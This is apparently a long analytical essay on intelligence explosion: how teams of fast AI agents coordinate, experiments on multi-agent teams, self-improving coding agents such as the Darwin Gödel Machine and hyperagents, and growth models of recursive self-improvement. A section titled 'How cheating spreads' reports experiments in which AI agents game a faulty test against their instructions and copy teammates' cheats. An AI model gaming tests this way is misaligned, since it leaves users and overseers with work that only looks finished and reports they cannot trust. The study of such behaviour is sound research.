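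A team that thinks a thousand times faster avoids this penalty. Its members do the same work in the same order as before, with no added colleagues to get in their way, so they make a thousand times the progress per day if they never have to wait for anything outside the team. That is about 32 times as much as a thousand normal-speed copies achieve with λ = 0.5, and about eight times as much with λ = 0.7. Matching the fast team would take a million normal-speed copies in the first case and about 19,000 in the second. Growth models often leave out this difference because they treat one researcher working at ten times normal speed as equivalent to ten researchers, and apply λ to the total.

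### Messages between minds

Loosemore and Goertzel doubt that communication between artificial minds would slow an intelligence explosion much. They argue that research on intelligence has so many separate parts that a mind waiting for a free communication channel could always work on something else.

They are clearly right about cable capacity. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a mind running 1,000 times faster would produce 150,000 words a minute, or roughly 15 kilobytes a second. A good home internet connection could carry hundreds of such conversations. Attention is much scarcer than bandwidth. A mind that tries to follow 999 colleagues will get nothing else done, and running all of them faster doesn't help, because the amount to read grows as fast as their reading speed. Genewein and colleagues think the speed at which AI systems take in information could partly solve this.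 An artificial chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers.

Communication delays matter more as minds get faster. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, the distance to the far side of the Earth, and signals in optical fibre take about 50% longer. To minds running 1,000 times faster than humans, 67 milliseconds would seem like about a minute. At a million times human speed, it would seem like about 18 hours, and a reply to a question would seem to take a day and a half. Loosemore and Goertzel expect such delays not to matter for the first few tenfold increases in speed, which seems right for a thousandfold speed-up. At a million times, minds working closely together would have to be in the same building. Groups on different continents could still exchange results, much as scientists once did by letter.

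### When teams of AI agents beat one agent

Experiments with current AI agents give some idea of how these drawbacks and benefits balance. A fair test gives the team and the single agent the same amount of computing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) examines when a fixed budget does more good spread across many agents than spent on making one agent stronger.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In another a coordinator handed out the work, in a third the agents debated as equals, and the last combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. The tests used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are the results for five of the six sets of tasks:

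| Tasks | Worst team against one agent | Best team against one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial questions divide well, because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. The steps of the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. In one task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the stores, though neither job needed a separate agent, and the team used up its budget on messages. Coordination overhead ranged from 58% for agents working separately to 515% for teams with both a coordinator and direct discussion.

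Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Their formula accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in results, although it picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment that favours single agents more strongly. With equal computing power, one agent almost always matched or beat five team designs on two sets of multi-step reasoning problems. The researchers attribute this to information being lost whenever one agent hands work to another. For agents that serve users, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that anyone who proposes a team should have to show that it helps.

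These comparisons measure the quality of the work, but teams can also save time. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* adds that they can use memory better, because a single agent that does five unrelated jobs in a row still has the first four in its working memory when it gets to the fifth.

Teams did much better in a later experiment with longer tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, 2026) gave agents twelve hours for each of 12 tasks, including speeding up programs for AI chips and writing computer-checkable proofs. Agents could have their work scored automatically as often as they liked. The researchers ran 100 copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, either separately or as ten teams of ten, and kept the best result. Each team had a forum where members posted what they had tried. The best of the ten teams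 beat the best of the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average.

Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks. The ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%, and it did worse than a team of 64, though the researchers ran these large teams only a few times. Agents quickly copy success. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying helps a small team build on what it finds, but it makes a large team settle on one approach too early, whereas ten separate teams can settle on different approaches.

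When the researchers replaced the forum with a manager who assigned all the work, teams did worse than unconnected agents on the three tasks reported. Workers sat idle, which Loosemore and Goertzel had thought very unlikely, but they were waiting for the manager and not for a slow connection. In Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, by contrast, teams with a coordinator did best. This is probably because a coordinator can divide a financial question into parts in advance, whereas agents searching for a faster program need to hear about each other's discoveries as they happen.

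### How cheating spreads

Agents that copy each other's good ideas also copy bad ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and could see its tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

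When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. An AI reviewer let through only one cheat in 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record also cheated.

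Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rules. In a different experiment, however, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. The 70% fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Shulman's plan to keep replacing working copies with fresh ones might therefore stop some bad habits from spreading.

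The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A team made up entirely of copies of one model is likely to share that model's honesty or its weakness. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

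### Whether numbers can replace talent

A team may work well together and still fail because its members aren't good enough for the problem. Tadepalli points out that in the standard economic model of research, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to many mediocre AI systems working together.

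Many researchers working on a problem can make up for limited individual talent if each has some chance of success and someone can recognise a good answer. If each student has a one in a hundred chance of solving a problem, a hundred students working independently have a 63% chance that at least one will solve it. Adding students doesn't help if none of them has any chance, and a correct answer may go unnoticed if nobody can tell that it's right.

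Wang and colleagues' tasks met both conditions, and using more agents partly made up for using a weaker model. At the same total cost, teams of the small model beat five agents running a much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four of eight tasks. On a difficult mathematical proof, a single small agent scored 3.5 out of 100 on average and the best of 100 scored 19, but eight teams of ten reached 52, compared with 48 for the five stronger agents.

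Simply making more attempts brings rapidly shrinking gains. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A better model or a better way of working together raises the mean.

In Tadepalli's own model, AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how much it makes up, an unlimited number of AIs that could do half the tasks would raise total output to at most about six times what the human researchers produce alone. If they could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

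Tadepalli then uses recent data to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. Each time the total amount of research done doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.1 times as much automated research, barely more than the doubling that acceleration requires. Each doubling of research also cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit on output elevenfold. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the data, both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the slower of the two in 80%.

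The estimates suggest that the supply of automated researchers is the more likely bottleneck, although Tadepalli starts by doubting that numbers can replace quality. This result depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, but some short tasks need a rare insight. The model also treats quality and cost as interchangeable within each task, so enough cheap, adequate work counts as much as outstanding work. Tadepalli acknowledges that the objection about the students and Radford still applies within a task, but finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

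## Whether minds can design better minds than themselves

A team of artificial researchers completes a round of self-improvement only if it can design a mind better than its own members. Good spent one sentence on this step. Chalmers spells it out in three premises, so that a critic has to choose which one to deny:

1. People will build AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
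2. If they do, AI+ will follow, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning only if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities. A war or a ban could stop them. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them to or because they realise that a successor wouldn't serve their interests. Chalmers thinks failures of motivation are the most likely obstacle to an explosion.

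Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by appeal to emulation, arguing that the brain is a machine and that engineers will eventually be able to copy its workings. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should do so much faster. He gives this evolutionary argument a smaller role in a later reply to critics, after Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone to observe the result, so its success on Earth doesn't show how much luck it needed.

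### From human-level to superhuman machines

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Emulation has a similar problem, because once a copy behaves like the original brain, making it more exact doesn't make it more intelligent.

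Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, because developers can nearly always improve a program or run a learning process for longer. Chalmers expects that if emulation came first, emulated researchers would soon help to find an extendible method. The premise would fail if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence, or if they could create intelligence up to exactly their own level but no higher, though either would be a remarkable coincidence.

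The AI researcher Drew McDermott objects that no method is extendible without limit. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) puts the objection mathematically, claiming that no method is extendible in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly find any answer it can quickly check, and nearly all computer scientists believe it is false.

Chalmers answers that the second premise needs only a small extension, from the human level to somewhat above it, and that the third doesn't rely on extendible methods. He never expected one method to keep working at every level, because cleverer systems would think of new ones. This answer seems right. Results about P and NP concern how quickly the work grows as problems get larger without limit, so they are weak evidence about whether one particular human-level program can be improved.

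### Whether better minds are better designers

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Intelligence then passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for that many generations to produce this result.

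Recursive self-improvement could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. Chalmers takes a third obstacle, diminishing returns, most seriously. If successive generations improved by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%. He argues against this that Alan Turing's ability was greater than an average person's by a fairly small amount, yet Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have invented nothing important.

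The comparison shows that a small advantage can decide whether a particular invention happens, but not that the next small advantage will achieve as much. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case made by Chalmers and others rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

"10% more intelligent" also has no agreed meaning. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, someone can construct another on which it fails. He offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only an ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, such as programming. Other abilities would rise too if they are correlated with it, which he finds more plausible for doing science than for being happy. This version is much easier to test, and most of the self-improving systems researchers have built write code.

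Chalmers reports that a teacher at one of his talks suggested a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Define a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains ultimately limit what any teacher can do. Designers of machines may be able to escape this limit, but only by changing the brain as well as the lessons.

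### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, attacked the whole idea in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

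Chollet begins by arguing from the "no free lunch" theorem that general intelligence does not exist. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded on his blog that the theorem is trivial, since it means only that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. The real world is full of patterns, and a mind that is good at finding them does well in many parts of it. Yudkowsky's example is that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

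Chollet mainly argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system. Children who grow up without human company never acquire normal human abilities, and people with very high IQs do not take over the world. Billions of people, with their books and tools, have built the knowledge that makes AI possible. No single person could design a mind greater than their own, so Chollet sees no reason why a single AI could.

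MIRI replies that human limits are a poor guide to what is possible. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his career is little evidence of what a mind with those advantages could do. People spent centuries learning to play the board game Go. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games, far surpassed every human player after playing against itself for three days.

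AlphaGo Zero is good evidence against the claim that no single system can outdo a civilisation, but Go is a special case. The program knew the rules exactly, could play out a game in moments, and always learned who had won. An AI trying to design a better mind has no such clear test of whether it has succeeded. Yudkowsky himself expects this kind of obstacle to slow progress somewhat. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, without faster computers for their experiments, progress might speed up only fiftyfold.

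Culture is less of an obstacle than Chollet suggests. Chalmers notes that builders can give an AI a body, companions and a culture if it needs them. Today's language models learn from human writing, which already gives them much of what a child would learn from its surroundings. To go beyond that writing, they need a way to test which of their new ideas are true.

### Reading a design without understanding it

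People can read their own genome, about three billion letters of DNA, but still cannot redesign themselves to be more intelligent. An AI that can read its own code might also be unable to make itself more intelligent.

Humans have difficulty designing better minds partly because tests are slow. Geneticists who altered an embryo to try to raise its intelligence would have to wait about twenty years for the result. The trial would be unethical, and they could not undo the change. An AI team can alter a copy, test it the same day, and go back to the earlier version if the change does harm. Even an emulation that had to grow up from infancy would reach age twenty in about a week at 1,000 times human speed.

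The objection still has some force for trained neural networks. A large network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which to change. Developers instead work on the much shorter program that trains the network. They wrote that program and understand at least what each part does.

An emulation has no such program behind it, and its makers may not know why it works. The researcher Igor Aleksander objected to Chalmers that designing anything above the human level would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people can build an emulation before they understand it, then learn from it, because it is much easier to experiment on than a living brain. An experimenter could stop it, look at any neuron, change one connection, and run it again from the same moment. He added that machine learning may reach high intelligence by a route unlike the human one,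 in which case self-knowledge isn't needed.

### How a team could go about it

The approach that requires the least understanding is to train many copies in different ways and keep the best, as Shulman proposed for emulations. Language models already do something similar. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes STaR, a method in which a model works through many problems and trains only on the reasoning that led to correct answers. In a later method, Absolute Zero, the model also makes up its own problems and checks the answers by running code. Both methods need a reliable way to check answers. When a model revises its work using only its own judgment, the result can be worse than the first attempt.

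Editing an emulation, which Shulman also suggested, relies mainly on trial and error too. A team might add neurons to one region or change how readily synapses strengthen. At 1,000 times human speed, a month of tests takes about 43 minutes, so one machine could try some 12,000 variants in a year. If only one in a thousand helped, the team would find about a dozen improvements. The tests would have to be broad, because an edit that raised scores on puzzles might harm the emulation's judgment in ways the puzzles don't measure.

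A better learning algorithm would benefit every mind trained with it. A team can look for one by trial and error, but *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a shortage of good ideas can hold up the whole search. The paper's system, DeepEvolve, searches for scientific algorithms by changing code and testing the results. It clearly outperformed a search that only mutated programs when it researched the problem before writing code and had help with debugging.

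Training a successor from scratch requires the most understanding. A full training run is too slow and expensive to repeat thousands of times, so the team has to test its ideas on small models and judge which will still work on a large one. It also offers the largest gains, because a new network can exceed the old one in every respect, whereas better tools and instructions leave the network unchanged.

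### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and selection, on the software that trains Google's own AI. A person writes the instructions, an example program to start from, and an evaluator that scores each attempt (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Language models then suggest changes to the code. The evaluator runs each new version, and the system saves the best ones as possible starting points for further changes.

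AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix calculation in Gemini, Google's main language model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also made a widely used piece of AI software up to 32.5% faster. This kind of work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

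*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve's language model often designs a program to search for solutions to a mathematical problem, instead of proposing them itself. The program can then try many candidates with little compute. On a collection of open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

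Gemini models suggest AlphaEvolve's changes, so Gemini helps to improve its own training, but this feedback loop is weak. A 1% saving in training time ends a three-month run about a day early, which makes the next Gemini cheaper to train but doesn't make it more intelligent. People also chose each problem and wrote each test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their program is a coding agent, a language model with tools and instructions for working on software. The agent edits its own tools and instructions, then attempts a set of programming tasks.

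The search began with one simple agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent read the record of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it. Every version that could still edit code went into an archive. In later rounds, the search picked parents from the whole archive, favoring agents that scored well and had few descendants. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only the current best agent would have lost that lineage.

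| Programming tasks | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (faults in real software) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

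Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes as the agents evolved, so the third and fourth rows show that most of the improvements were not specific to one model. The changes were sensible and modest. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a model choose the best one. A good human engineer would have thought of these, and the final agent only matched the best open human-designed agent on SWE-bench.

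Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether self-improvement mattered by running the search again with the first agent making all the changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. In the full version they kept rising for longer, which suggests that better coders were also better at improving coders. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and nobody knows how much further scores would have risen in a longer one.

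The language model inside the agent never changed, and its abilities limited the agent's. The agent could improve only the parts of itself outside the model. The paper left rewriting the program that trains the model for future work because of the cost.

### Whether the improver improved

*What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that a series of better agents does not show that the procedure producing them has improved. A fixed procedure can produce improvements for a long time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that tells an agent how to look for its next improvement, and that step was fixed.

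Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that step editable as well. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other, the improver, rewrites both parts. They ran it for 100 rounds on two jobs unlike ordinary coding: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. These are the median scores on tasks that the search had not used:

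| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent with its improver held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full version did much better than the one with a fixed improver, but its lead over the version people adapted by hand could be chance. The first agent's scores of zero also exaggerate the progress, because it failed at predicting acceptance simply by giving its answers in the wrong format.

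In a further experiment, the researchers tested the improver directly. They froze improvers that had developed on those two jobs and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents scored 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the original, unpractised improver with the same number of attempts. When the researchers transferred the improver without the agent it had built, the score was still 0.620. So the improver had learned something useful about improving agents. It now kept a record of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong. One note recorded that the last change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, and set out a planned correction.

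The advantage did not keep growing. After 200 rounds with an editable improver, hyperagents that started from earlier experience reached 0.640 and those that started fresh reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Earlier experience brought good results sooner but did not clearly lead to better ones. Part of the early gain again came from getting the answer format right. The system also raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 0.561 to 0.601 when it started from a strong grader that people had designed.

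Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that this does not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two designs that change other parts of the loop. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Both are still ways to get more out of an existing model.

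### Original ideas where answers can be checked

A team that designs minds may need new ideas as well as faster code and better note-keeping. Results in mathematics are evidence that AI can produce such ideas. AlphaEvolve beat the best known results on open problems, including how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11-dimensional space. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to establish new results about how hard it is to come close to the best answer to certain problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

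These results show that an AI that has learned from human culture can add to it, which makes it hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. They don't refute Chollet's point about culture, since AlphaEvolve's language models had learned from human work and people chose the problems.

AlphaEvolve also had a reliable test, because a computer can check exactly whether a proposed arrangement of spheres works. Some parts of designing minds have tests that are nearly as good. A computer can time a calculation to see whether it is faster, and measure how well a small network predicts text it hasn't seen. In those areas, the mathematical results are good evidence that AIs doing research will find ideas that people have missed.

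A whole mind is much harder to test. A network that predicts text well may still reason badly over a long project, and an idea that works in a small network may fail in a large one, where each trial can take months. An agent may also score well because it has learned to pass the test without doing the work, as most of the agents in Vaid's experiments did after seeing a teammate get away with it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, a self-improving system could make the fault worse with each generation.

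## How self-improvement compounds: the mathematics of growth

A better mind speeds up the next round of research. But the team that designed it has already used the easiest improvements, and that slows the next round down. Researchers use mathematical models of an intelligence explosion to estimate which effect is stronger.

### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

One of the first of these models appeared in Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, artificial researchers work on making computer chips faster, and the first doubling takes them two years. After each doubling, they move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. Chip speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

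Solomonoff's own equations give more gradual growth. The price of computing was then halving about every four years. He assumed that it would fall at a rate proportional to the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and that someone would keep buying machines to enlarge that community. Once machines had doubled the community's size, the price would halve every two years. If a year's spending could at first buy machines equal to the whole human computer-science community, the equations reach infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because falling prices eventually matter far more than the budget.

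Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working near that point, and expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He also recognized their weak assumption, that the same amount of research will always halve the price again. Past reductions had depended on radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits.

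In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest assumption that would still lead to infinite knowledge. He supposed that computers produce new knowledge at a rate that depends on their total power. If doubling the world's knowledge doubles that power, knowledge grows only exponentially. If doubling knowledge quadruples the power, because there are twice as many computers and each is twice as powerful, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth.

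In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec showed that the threshold is even lower. A quantity reaches infinity in a finite time whenever its growth rate is proportional to the quantity raised to any power greater than 1. Lowering the power from 2 to 1.1 makes this take ten times as long, and lowering it to 1.01 makes it take a hundred times as long, but the singularity doesn't disappear until the power reaches 1.

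The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a formula just above that boundary, in which the speed of growth is proportional to the quantity times its logarithm. The number of doublings then grows exponentially. For example, if a quantity starts at 2 and is squared every year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Such a quantity grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought this more plausible because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

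### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that the main question is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much additional thinking minds get back when they spend their thinking on making larger, faster or better-designed minds.

He illustrates the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to in the next round. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

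An intelligence "fizzle" happens when k is well below 1. For example, if improvement rises only as the logarithm of effort, a thousand units of effort bring 6.908 units of improvement. Reinvesting these raises the total to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which might eventually double every few months. If k is well above 1, the result is an explosion, in which an AI can reinvest its gains at once without waiting for new chip factories.

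The reactor also shows how much the length of a round matters. Its k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. This was slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that come out late, when the products of earlier splits break down. If the neutrons that come out immediately had given a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster with the same return per round.

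### The standard model

Most recent work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A usually means software efficiency, or how much work a given set of chips can do. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for each one's productivity. The exponent λ represents the penalty for duplicated work. Solomonoff suspected that a single large machine would avoid this penalty because its parts would have full access to each other's thoughts, whereas human colleagues have to share theirs by talking.

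The exponent β (beta) measures the fishing-out effect, which makes each further improvement harder to find than the last. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A takes 1.32 times as long as the one before, and with β = 0.9, it takes 1.87 times as long. Industries from farming to semiconductors have kept up steady progress only by putting more and more effort into research.

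Automated research provides that extra effort without hiring anyone. If researchers are programs, their number is the computing power available to run them, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β. Growth accelerates by itself if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Here are two cases in which the first doubling takes 100 days:

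| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.23 times as long |
| Second doubling | 87 days | 123 days |
| Third doubling | 76 days | 152 days |
| Tenth doubling | 29 days | 650 days |
| Total for ten doublings | 1.6 years | 8.3 years |

The duplication penalty is the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the first column, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 2.1 years. In the second, software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient, but this takes over eight years.

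A simpler way to think about r is to count research papers, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson do in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose one AI writes a paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress is slowing down. The boundary is four papers, which would take the two AIs two months, the same time as the first doubling.

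Software can improve a lot even when r is low. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling in efficiency takes one month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes 32 times more efficient in about ten months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the model to loops with more steps. They take the percentage by which each step's output rises when its input rises by 1%, multiply these percentages around each loop, and add the results for all the loops. Growth accelerates if the total is above 1. In the standard model the total is λ + (1 − β), which gives the same condition as before. Their calibration suggests that current AI is below the threshold. They also point out that any step can weaken, so acceleration might be temporary.

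### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research, because r also describes human research. Suppose a field's workforce and its technology both grow at steady rates. The technology's growth rate stays constant only if the gain from extra researchers exactly cancels the fishing-out effect, which happens when the technology grows r times as fast as the workforce. Dividing the technology's growth rate by the workforce's therefore gives r.

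Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to AI. From 2012 to 2022, the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months, while the number of researchers grew more slowly. The plausible range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate does not establish that r is above 1. The number of researchers is also a rough measure of effort, since it leaves out how good they are and how much computing power each one has. The estimate for algorithms in general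 is weaker still, because it divides 28% annual improvement by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer-science degrees.

Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to about 1 to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable, and because developers can improve a system after its main training. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, mainly because past gains came while computing power was growing quickly.

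A little over four months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden went through the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025):

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
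| Researchers get no larger computers to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their final figure of 1.2. Most of their adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, and the first is particularly uncertain. It converts gains in capability into an equivalent number of extra copies, using small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, and with the other adjustments kept in the same proportions, their estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

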